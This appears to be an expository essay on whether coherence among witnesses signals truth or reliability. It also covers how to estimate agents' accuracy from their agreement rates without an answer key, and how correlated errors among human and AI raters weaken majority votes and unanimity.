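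Two good witnesses are seldom both wrong, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in the first set. With poor witnesses, two mistakes are quite possible, and the 70% chance of two false claims greatly lowers the probability that the second set is true. Whichever set is more coherent on a given measure, it is less likely to be true than the other at one of the two levels of reliability.

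Bovens and Hartmann compare their result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, since both show that a few reasonable conditions cannot all hold together. They think the weakest condition is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. They had already developed a proposal without it in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), where one set is at least as coherent as another only if, at every level of reliability, it gives at least as large a share of the greatest possible boost in confidence. This leaves the two sets in the table unranked. The proposal preserves the link between coherence and truth where a ranking exists, but it gives no guidance in cases like this one.

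### When coherence does track reliability

In Olsson's scenario, the Shogenji measure fails as a guide to the claim but works as a guide to the witnesses. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, give a general formula for this link. For two witnesses, let *m* be the trust in each after that witness's own report, and let *C* be the Shogenji measure of their claims. Then

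trust after both reports = m(mC + 1 − m) / (m²C + 1 − m²)

The measure, C, multiplies the weight of the case in which both witnesses are reliable, because two reliable witnesses can make their reports only if both claims are true. It does not change the weight of the other cases. With m at 0.2, two accusations of Smith have a C of 10 and raise trust to 0.41, while conflicting accusations have a C of 0 and lower it to 0.17. Two unrelated claims have a C of 1 and leave trust at 0.20. If one witness says "Smith or Jones" and the other says "Smith or Brown", C is 2.5 and trust rises to about 0.25.

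The formula shows why the measure is reliability-conducive for two witnesses. Schubert had proved in 2011 that trust in two witnesses always rises with the measure, even if their claims only partly overlap. Among the measures examined in Schubert's *Coherence reasoning* (2012), it is the only one with this property when any number of witnesses make the same claim.

The link is closest when either all the witnesses are reliable or none of them is. The probability that reliable witnesses give a set of reports is then the probability that all its claims are true. For witnesses who guess independently, it is the product of the claims' separate probabilities. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the Shogenji measure, which is therefore the likelihood ratio for the witnesses' reliability. Two accusations of Smith have a measure of 10, so they raise the odds of reliability from 1:4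 to 10:4, a trust of 71% instead of 41%. A third accusation multiplies the odds by another 10 and raises trust to 96%. If any two witnesses conflict, all of them must be unreliable.

Schubert and Olsson point out that this version is natural when every report comes from one witness. They also cite a study by Neil Brewer and colleagues that found that people's judgements of a witness's credibility depend more on whether the witness's own statements are consistent than on whether they match other witnesses' statements. The model gives some support to this habit, but only if unreliable witnesses make up each answer afresh. A witness who picks a suspect at random and then sticks to the story has a 10% chance of naming Smith twice, the same as a reliable witness, so repeating the accusation leaves trust at 20%.

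Schubert and Olsson argue that courts should care more about reliability than about truth, drawing on the Evidentiary Value Model, which Swedish philosophers developed in the 1970s. On that view, a judge should ask how probable it is that the evidence proves guilt, rather than how probable guilt is. In Bengt Hansson's example, 98% of habitual criminals who are prosecuted again are found guilty, but this alone is not enough to convict one of them. In the ten-suspect model, two accusations make Smith 58% likely to be guilty, but there is a 53% chance that at least one of his accusers is reliable. The difference comes from cases where both accusers guessed and happened to be right. A court may have good reason to leave those cases out, but a detective deciding whom to investigate next has no reason to.

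### Three reports that cannot all be true

The link with reliability fails too when three or more witnesses make different claims and are reliable independently of one another. Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no coherence measure is reliability-conducive in general. The proof uses three claims that cannot all be true, although each pair of them fits together. The ten suspects supply an example:

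- The first witness says that it was Smith or Jones.
- The second says that it was Jones or Brown.
- The third says that it was Smith or Brown.

Any two of these claims share one suspect, and their Shogenji measure is 2.5. No suspect appears in all three, so the measure for the whole set is 0. Suppose a reliable witness names the culprit and one other suspect picked at random, while an unreliable witness picks both at random. A single report then leaves trust unchanged, as before.

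To find the trust after all three reports, take the initial probability of each combination of reliable witnesses and multiply it by the Shogenji measure of their claims. With a trust of 20%, the weights are as follows:

No witness reliable: 0.8³ = 0.512

Exactly one reliable: 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384

Exactly two reliable: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.24

All three reliable: 0.2³ × 0 = 0

The weights add up to 1.136. The first witness is reliable in a third of the second weight and two thirds of the third, which together make 0.288. Dividing 0.288 by 1.136 gives 25%, so the three reports raise trust in the first witness from 20% to 25%. If the initial trust is 90%, the same calculation gives 65%, so the reports lower it.

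Someone who suspects that all three witnesses are guessing should be impressed that every pair fits, but anyone who expected all three to be reliable has learned that at least one is not. In this example, the evidence raises trust that starts below about 55% and lowers trust that starts above it.

Three reports on unrelated matters, by contrast, leave trust unchanged whatever its starting level. A measure that scores these unrelated reports as more coherent than the reports about the suspects is therefore wrong when trust starts at 20%, and a measure that scores them as less coherent is wrong when trust starts at 90%. The Shogenji measure is wrong in the first case, because it gives the unrelated reports a 1 and the reports about the suspects a 0. The formula that Schubert and Olsson published a year later avoids the problem by applying the measure to every subset of the claims as well as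 to the whole set, but it no longer gives a single score for coherence.

### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that the proofs hold the wrong things equal. Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, defends a different list of what to hold equal for the Shogenji measure: the product of the claims' initial probabilities, the probability of receiving these reports, and the reliability of the sources, including how often they report a claim that is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that all the claims are true is then the Shogenji measure multiplied by a constant, so it always rises with coherence.

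Schubert objected that coherence cannot vary under these conditions. Schupbach responded with a counterexample. Two independent claims each have an initial probability of 50%, and the witnesses report true claims 75% of the time and false ones 25% of the time. One can then lower the initial probability that both claims are true from 25% to 17% without breaking any of the conditions. The Shogenji measure falls from 1 to 0.68, and the probability that both claims are true, given the reports, falls from 56% to 38%.

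Olsson objects more broadly that one should not hold constant anything that itself affects coherence, as the product of the initial probabilities does. Schupbach replies that a study of diet and lung cancer should control for smoking, even though smoking affects diet. This is a fair point, but the conditions make the result very narrow. When two witnesses make the same claim, fixing the product of the initial probabilities also fixes the claim's probability, and so the Shogenji measure. Schupbach's result therefore does not apply to comparisons between rows of the table with different numbers of suspects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding ever stronger conditions risks making coherence truth-conducive by definition.

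Another response to the impossibility results is to question whether coherence depends only on what the witnesses claim. In their paper on higher-order beliefs, Schubert and Olsson imagine that two witnesses say that Jones did it, while a third says the first is reliable and a fourth says the second is. The four reports seem to support one another, since the first two witnesses are more likely to be reliable if they agree. But before anyone has spoken, whether the witnesses are reliable is unrelated to whether Jones did it. A measure that uses only those initial probabilities therefore assigns the reports no more mutual support than if the third witness had predicted wind and the fourth an economic depression. Schubert and Olsson conclude that the impossibility results may not apply to sets that include claims about reliability. Judging coherence then requires a good deal of knowledge about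 matters outside one's own beliefs.

Other philosophers defend only a weaker link between coherence and truth. In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche argues that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth. The increase may be small, and the argument does not show that the more coherent of two stories is more probable.

Staffan Angere used computer simulations to test how often the more coherent of two sets of statements is also the more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is in most cases for almost all the established measures of coherence, although some do better than others. Hartmann and Trpin also judge measures by how well they track truth, and they propose a new one that does better than competing measures. They argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is lacking.

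These results make coherence a reasonable rule of thumb, but its success rate depends on the mix of cases. With two witnesses and an initial trust of 20%, the Shogenji measure ranks Smith's probability of guilt correctly whenever both compared cases have at least six suspects, and wrongly whenever both have six or fewer. Someone who mostly deals with short lists of suspects would do badly by following the measure, even if it did well on average in a simulation.

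## Calculating accuracy from agreement rates

The witness models start with an assumed probability that a witness is reliable, such as 20%. This assumption isn't necessary when agents answer many questions. If three agents answer the same few thousand yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, we can calculate each agent's accuracy from how often each pair agrees. We can do this without knowing any of the right answers, although we need one assumption about the agents that doesn't come from their answers.

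### Three agents and three rates

Suppose that one agent is right with probability p and another with probability q, whether the true answer is yes or no, and that their answers are conditionally independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 1 − 2p − 2q + 4pq, which factorises:

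2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

An agent's *edge* over guessing is 2p − 1. It is 1 for an agent who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Agents who are right 90% and 80% of the time have edges of 0.8 and 0.6. The product of their edges is 0.48, so they agree on 74% of questions.

With only two agents, we can't work out their accuracies from the 74% agreement rate, because there is one equation and two unknowns. Accuracies of 90% and 80% fit, but so do 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. We can conclude only that if both agents beat chance, each is at least 74% accurate, since the other can't be more than 100% accurate.

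A third agent adds one unknown and two equations. Suppose the agreement rates are as follows:

First and second agents: 74%, so their edges multiply to 0.48

First and third agents: 66%, so their edges multiply to 0.32

Second and third agents: 62%, so their edges multiply to 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last cancels the second and third agents' edges and leaves the square of the first agent's edge:

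0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The first agent's edge is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two agents, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the same solution in terms of error rates.

The calculation needs many questions. With 100 questions, luck can easily move an agreement rate by four or five percentage points. If the last rate were 58% instead of 62%, the first agent's estimated accuracy would jump from 90% to 99%, and at 56% it would be an impossible 107%. With 10,000 questions, the typical error in a rate is about half a point, which shifts the estimate by about one point. All three agents also need some skill. If the third one guesses, both of its agreement rates are 50%, and the formula for the first agent becomes zero divided by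 zero.

### The mirror solution

The square root of 0.64 can be 0.8 or −0.8. If the first agent's edge is −0.8, the three accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. The first two agents are then both right on 2% of questions and both wrong on 72%, so they still agree on 74%. The other two agreement rates do not change either.

Batchelder and Romney had this same problem with their reversed answer key. Asking more questions doesn't solve it, because both solutions fit any set of answers equally well. The data can show that agents are on opposite sides, but not which side is right. If the third agent were right only 30% of the time, it would agree with the other two on 34% and 38% of questions. The accuracies could then be 90%, 80% and 30%, or 10%, 20% and 70%.

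We therefore have to assume something about the agents' skill. Platanios and colleagues assume that every agent beats chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume only that more than half do, which is enough to choose the first set of accuracies in the last example. Either assumption is reasonable for doctors who read X-rays, but riskier for questions on which a misconception is popular, or for predictions of share prices, where most forecasters may be close to chance and some below it.

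### Agents who favour one answer

The formula also assumes that an agent is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. It would estimate 90% accuracy for each of three raters who pass 90% of items at random, because they would agree with one another 82% of the time. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* makes the same assumption and found in 1,200 simulated datasets that its estimates held up fairly well when raters were biased, but the example of the random raters shows that this tolerance has limits.

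A better measure subtracts the agreement that comes from both agents favoring the same answer. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) counts a yes as 1 and a no as −1 and uses the *covariance* of two agents' answers, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For two of the random raters, the average product is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Each rater's average answer is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 is also 0.64, so the covariance is zero, as it should be for raters who answer at random.

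For conditionally independent agents, Parisi and colleagues prove that

covariance = (1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' *balanced accuracies*. An agent's balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on questions whose true answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose true answer is no. b is the share of questions whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no. Nobody knows b, but it affects every pair in the same way, so it doesn't change the ranking of the agents.

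With many agents there are far more pairs than agents, so the method of Parisi and colleagues gives each agent a number such that the product of any two agents' numbers matches their covariance as closely as possible. Statisticians call the method *spectral* because the numbers come from the leading eigenvector of the table of covariances. In simulations with 100 agents, 600 questions and balanced accuracies from 30% to 80%, the method ranked the best agent first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

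Jaffe and colleagues go from a ranking to the actual hit rates and false-alarm rates. They estimate b from how the answers of three agents vary together, which requires independence among three agents at a time, not only between pairs. Three agents are enough because their answers provide as many free numbers as there are unknowns. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so seven of the frequencies are free. The seven unknowns are the two rates for each agent and the share of questions whose true answer is yes.

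Medical researchers often have only two tests to compare. In one population, the results sort people into four groups, which gives three free numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, apply the same two tests to a second population with a different disease rate. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, this adds three numbers but only one unknown, the second population's disease rate, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns.

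They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated disease rates were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test appeared to miss 3.4% of cases and give false alarms for 0.7% of healthy people, while the Tine test appeared to miss 3.1% and give false alarms for 1.6%. These data also have a mirror solution, which common sense is enough to reject because it implies that 97% of the people from the school district have tuberculosis.

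The sanatorium study included 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates. This is encouraging, especially since the tests may not have been independent. Hui and Walter suggest that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but these were both skin tests, and both could miss a patient whose skin failed to react. The culture results don't show how often the tests gave false alarms.

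### Estimating answers and agents together

The method that Dawid and Skene applied to the anaesthetists is more general. It allows more than two possible answers, and it estimates the answers as well as the agents' accuracy. The difficulty is circular, since scoring the agents requires the answers, and weighing the agents' answers requires their scores. Dawid and Skene start with a guess and improve it:

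1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each agent against the guessed answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to agents with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The full method gives each possible answer a probability and scores each agent with a table of how often the agent gives each answer for each true answer. Statisticians call this the *EM algorithm*, for "expectation" and "maximisation".

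On 1,000 questions, the three agents from before, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, would be expected to all give the same answer 510 times. The first agent would be outvoted 110 times, the second 150 times and the third 230 times. Scored against the majority vote, they get 89%, 85% and 77%. This overstates the accuracy of the weaker two, because when both are wrong and the best agent is right, they outvote it and are marked correct.

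| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After reweighting once | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After reweighting four times | 88.4% | 81.2% | 70.4% |
| Where the estimates settle | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and it is slow in this example. Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but with more agents the process can get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. On the real datasets that Parisi and colleagues tried, starting from their spectral estimate typically worked at least as well as starting from a majority vote. The starting point also determines which of the two mirror-image solutions the algorithm reaches. Starting from the reverse of the majority vote would give accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%,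 so using the majority vote at step 1 assumes that most agents beat chance.

The final accuracies can be used to decide how far to trust each answer. If yes and no are equally likely at first, an answer from the agent who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in its favor by 9. Answers from the other two, who are right 80% and 70% of the time, multiply the odds by 4 and 7/3, or by about 9.3 together, so when these two outvote the first agent, they are right only 51% of the time. If they were each 60% accurate, their combined factor would be 2.25, and it would be better to follow the first agent.

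The Dawid-Skene method can be only modestly more accurate than a simple vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports a test with 13 simulated, independent agents whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 92%. Majority voting got 97.8% of 160 questions right, and the Dawid-Skene method got 99.2%. With real AI models, several of which were variants of one another, the same method ranked the weakest group first.

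### Conflicting websites

The same circular problem arises when websites disagree about a book's authors or a city's population. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) uses the term *truth discovery* for combining conflicting information while estimating how reliable each source is.

A small example comes from Elsaesser, Everaere and Konieczny, in *Voting-based Methods for Evaluating Sources and Facts Reliability*. Four sources name the capitals of Brazil and Australia:

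| Source | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rio de Janeiro | Sydney |
| 2 | Brasilia | Canberra |
| 3 | Brasilia | Canberra |
| 4 | Brasilia | Sydney |

The vote on Australia's capital is tied at first, but Brasilia wins the vote on Brazil's by three to one. This lowers the first source's score to 0.25 and leaves the others at 0.75. In the next round, Canberra beats Sydney by 1.5 to 1. The final scores are 0 for the first source, 1 for the second and third, and 0.5 for the fourth. The method gets both capitals right, but two questions are far too few to treat a score of 1 as the probability that a source is right.

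Many truth-discovery algorithms have this weakness. In the Sums algorithm, a source's trust is the total belief in its claims, and the belief in a claim is the total trust of the sources that make it. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, object that it is hard to know what a score of 6 means. The TruthFinder algorithm treats trust as a probability and takes a claim to be false only if every source that makes it is wrong. Suppose two sources with trust of 80% and 70% give one birthplace for a politician, and a third with trust of 90% gives another. The first birthplace then gets a probability of 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94% and the second gets 90%, although at most one can be true.

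Pasternack and Roth's simplest model, SimpleLCA, avoids this. It assumes that a source gives the true answer with some fixed probability and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. If there are only two possible birthplaces, the model gives the first a probability of 51% and the second 49%. If there are ten, the first gets 89%, because two mistaken sources would rarely pick the same wrong place. The model estimates a source's honesty as the expected share of its claims that are true, using the same kind of loop as Dawid and Skene.

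### Which assumptions the answers can test

The table lists the main assumptions behind these methods.

| Assumption | What the answers alone can show |
|---|---|
| Errors are conditionally independent | Some violations, with four or more agents |
| Most agents beat chance | Nothing |
| Agents are equally accurate on yes and no | Both rates, if three agents are independent |
| There are enough questions | The likely size of the sampling error |
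| Tests work equally well in two populations | Almost nothing, with only two tests |
| Questions are equally difficult | Some violations, with many agents |

Three agreement rates can't test independence, because they are just enough to fix three accuracies. A fourth agent provides a check. If that agent is 60% accurate, its agreement rates with the other three should be 58%, 56% and 54%. One can divide the four agents into two pairs in three ways, and the four edges should have the same product each time:

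0.48 × 0.08 = 0.32 × 0.12 = 0.16 × 0.24 = 0.0384

If the third and fourth agents copied from each other and agreed 80% of the time, the first product would be 0.288 and the check would fail. Parisi and colleagues used a version of this check on 33 machine-learning programs. Where independence roughly held, one number per program accounted for more than 80% of the pattern in the covariances. In one group of datasets, where many of the programs did barely better than chance, that share averaged 51%.

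Platanios and colleagues tested their estimates against an answer key. Their programs judged whether a phrase named a city, a river or one of 13 other kinds of thing, using different clues such as nearby verbs or adjectives. With about 20,000 examples of each kind, the three-agent formula's estimates differed from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average. Some estimates were impossible or implied that a program did worse than chance, which Platanios and colleagues attribute to errors that were not independent.

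They then dropped the independence assumption. Four programs provide 11 agreement rates, counting those for groups of three and four, but there are 15 unknown error rates if any group may err together. Many solutions fit the data, so they chose the one in which errors were closest to independent. The average error in the estimates fell to 0.5 points, and the estimates ranked the four programs correctly for all 15 kinds of thing. On a brain-scan task, the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight programs and 11 points with only four of them. The preference for near-independence worked well in the first case, but no one could have known in advance from the programs' answers that it would.

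Uneven difficulty breaks independence even among agents who have never had contact. Suppose every agent gets the easy half of the questions right and is right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each agent is then 80% accurate overall. Two agents agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% in total, from which the three-agent formula gives an accuracy of 86%. The check with four agents doesn't reveal the error, because all the agreement rates are equal and so the three products are too.

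The five agents are unanimous on 54% of questions, whereas independent agents who were 86% accurate would be unanimous on 47%, which suggests that these agents are not independent. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the Dawid-Skene model to allow for how hard each item is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. Pasternack and Roth's model gives sources less credit for claims that a guesser would probably also make, such as those that most other sources already assert.

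Copying can also cause too much unanimity, just as easy questions can. The five agents would produce the same pattern if they had all copied half of their answers from one website. They would still be 80% accurate if the website was always right, but only 30% accurate if it was always wrong.

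## Independence and shared error

Conditional independence fails when one agent copies another, but it can also fail when the agents have never had any contact. Imagine two radiologists in different countries who read the same X-ray of a patient with a small tumour. If a rib hides the tumour, both will probably miss it, because they have the same evidence. If both learned from a textbook that describes such tumours badly, they may miss it even on a clear image, because they have the same training. Some tumours are also harder to see than average, so both radiologists are more likely to miss them. In each case, if we know that the patient has a tumour, learning that the first radiologist missed it gives us reason to expect that the second will too.

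The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent because the voters don't influence each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another, but common causes, such as a lying witness whom every juror heard or the heat in the courtroom, can still make votes correlated. We can treat the votes as independent only after accounting for these causes. If we know that a rib hides a tumour, one radiologist's failure to see it gives no further reason to expect the same mistake from a second. Without an answer key, though, we usually don't know which cases have a tumour hidden this way.

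### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. This method, N-version programming, relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

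Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits from one university do not explain the shared failures.

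Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

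Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and they caution that the result may not extend to others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes Hatton's partial replication on a different problem, where the versions also did not fail independently. Joint failures were still rare in the original experiment, at about one case in 800, so voting may have been worthwhile. However, they were ten times as common as they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

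### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each member has the same probability of being right, which is above 50%. If the members are also independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of a group of 3 is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

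Later versions relax some of these conditions, but independence is much harder to do without. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) mentions a 1989 proof that the majority's chance of being right still approaches 100% when members differ in skill, as long as their average accuracy is above 50%.

Suppose all the members see the same evidence, which is misleading in 10% of cases. Each member is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which is 66% of the time overall. The table compares this group with one whose members are also right 66% of the time but are fully independent.

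| Members | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, independent members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 73% |
| 11 | 84% | 87% |
| 101 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| No limit | 90% | 100% |

Sharing evidence makes a negligible difference in a group of three, but it keeps the larger group from being right more than 90% of the time. Adding members cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones, so the larger group is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading.

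The theorem does not apply even if we treat the two kinds of case separately. The members are independent within each kind, but they are not better than chance in both, which the theorem also requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. As we take more common causes into account, independence becomes more plausible, but we are also more likely to include circumstances in which most people get the answer wrong.

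### The effective number of agents

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 gives a rough idea of how much a group loses through shared error. For *n* agents whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*, then *n* agents carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent agents. The correlation is 0 for agents with independent errors and 1 for agents who always make their mistakes together. The formula holds because the average of *n* correlated errors varies as much as the average of this smaller number of independent errors. If the correlation is 0.3, ten agents are equivalent to about 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent agents. A hundred agents are equivalent to only 3.26, and adding more can't raise the number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

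In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven model families. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best model required the answer key.

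Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number was only 2.7 even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

Larger panels have had similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and instructions for judging product data were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 on the kind of task Kohli used. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent votes.

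The effective number is a better guide to the accuracy of averages than of majority votes. Suppose that everyone in a large group is right 60% of the time, and that all the others copy the same opinion leader on half of the questions. The correlation between two followers' errors is 0.25, so the formula gives an effective number of up to four independent members. But when the leader is wrong, each follower is right only 30% of the time, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority is therefore right 60% of the time, no more often than one person. If the followers copied only a tenth of the time, each would still be right 54% of the time when the leader was wrong, and a large enough majority would almost always be right.

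Voting can still help when the effective number of votes is low. The panel in *SynthAVE* had an effective number of only 2.6, but it outperformed each of its members. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 AI models to estimate how their errors are correlated, and then to choose how many votes a committee should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Both this method and the effective number require some questions with known answers, because nobody can measure how errors are correlated without knowing which answers are wrong.

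### Which AI models make the same mistakes

Giving the same wrong answer is a more direct sign of shared error between two models than missing the same questions, which can happen simply because the questions are hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models' wrong answers match in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. Among the 71 models in one collection, two that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among the 349 models in the other, where questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

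Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which makes it harder to assemble an independent panel from the best models. Part of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to share a mistake.

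Evidence on how much model families matter is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs in that panel combined models from different companies. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference. Choosing models from several companies may therefore help, but it doesn't make them independent.

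Closely related AI models can agree often without being accurate. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models records of an AI programmer's work and asked for the step where it first went wrong. Two versions of GPT-6 gave the same answer on 52 of 57 records, while no two judges from different model families agreed on more than 21. To check the answers, Shen and colleagues restarted the programmer from various points in 47 failed attempts and measured how often it went on to succeed. Each GPT-6 judge identified the step with the largest drop in the chance of success in only three of these attempts. Both also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful attempts.

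Shared errors can leave the correct answer in the minority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the study presents as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

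### When unanimity is suspicious

Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Shared error can therefore make unanimity much weaker evidence than it appears, and further agreement can even lower the probability that the answer is right.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a police line-up. Suppose the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each witness at a fair line-up picks a guilty suspect half the time and an innocent one a tenth of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is rigged, in which case every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not.

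| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilt, if the line-up is certainly fair | Guilt, with a 1% chance of rigging | Probability that it was rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 82% | 3% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 99% | 92% | 14% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 80% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 52% | 95% |

If a suspect is guilty and the line-up is fair, all ten witnesses would pick the suspect less than once in 1,000 times, so when all ten do, a rigged line-up is a much more likely explanation. Since rigging is as likely for innocent suspects as for guilty ones, the probability of guilt falls back towards its initial 50%. If just one of the ten witnesses had not picked the suspect, the line-up could not have been rigged to make every witness pick the suspect, and the probability of guilt would be above 99.99%.

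The effect is smaller but still large with the more realistic figures that Gunn and colleagues use. Based partly on a staged-crime experiment, they assume that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that a biased line-up leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. The probability is about 59% if ten out of ten witnesses pick the suspect, 82% if nine do, and more than 99% if seven do. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

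Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish rule about the Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases. According to the Talmud, a defendant whom all the judges found guilty went free, because the court had to postpone sentencing in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues show that such a rule could also have reduced false convictions, although they admit that real judges would have discussed the case and so would not have been independent even in a fair trial.

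Unanimity is suspicious only when honest agents would often fail to agree. If each witness at a fair line-up picked a guilty suspect 99% of the time, agreement among ten witnesses would be unsurprising, and the probability of guilt would be 99% even allowing for the chance that the line-up was rigged. The direction of the shared error also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a laboratory test indicates whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, but contamination can make it give "Britain" nearly every time. If 80% of contaminated pots really are British, a long run of "Britain" results leaves the probability that the pot is British at 80% instead of 50%.

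### How copying reverses a ranking

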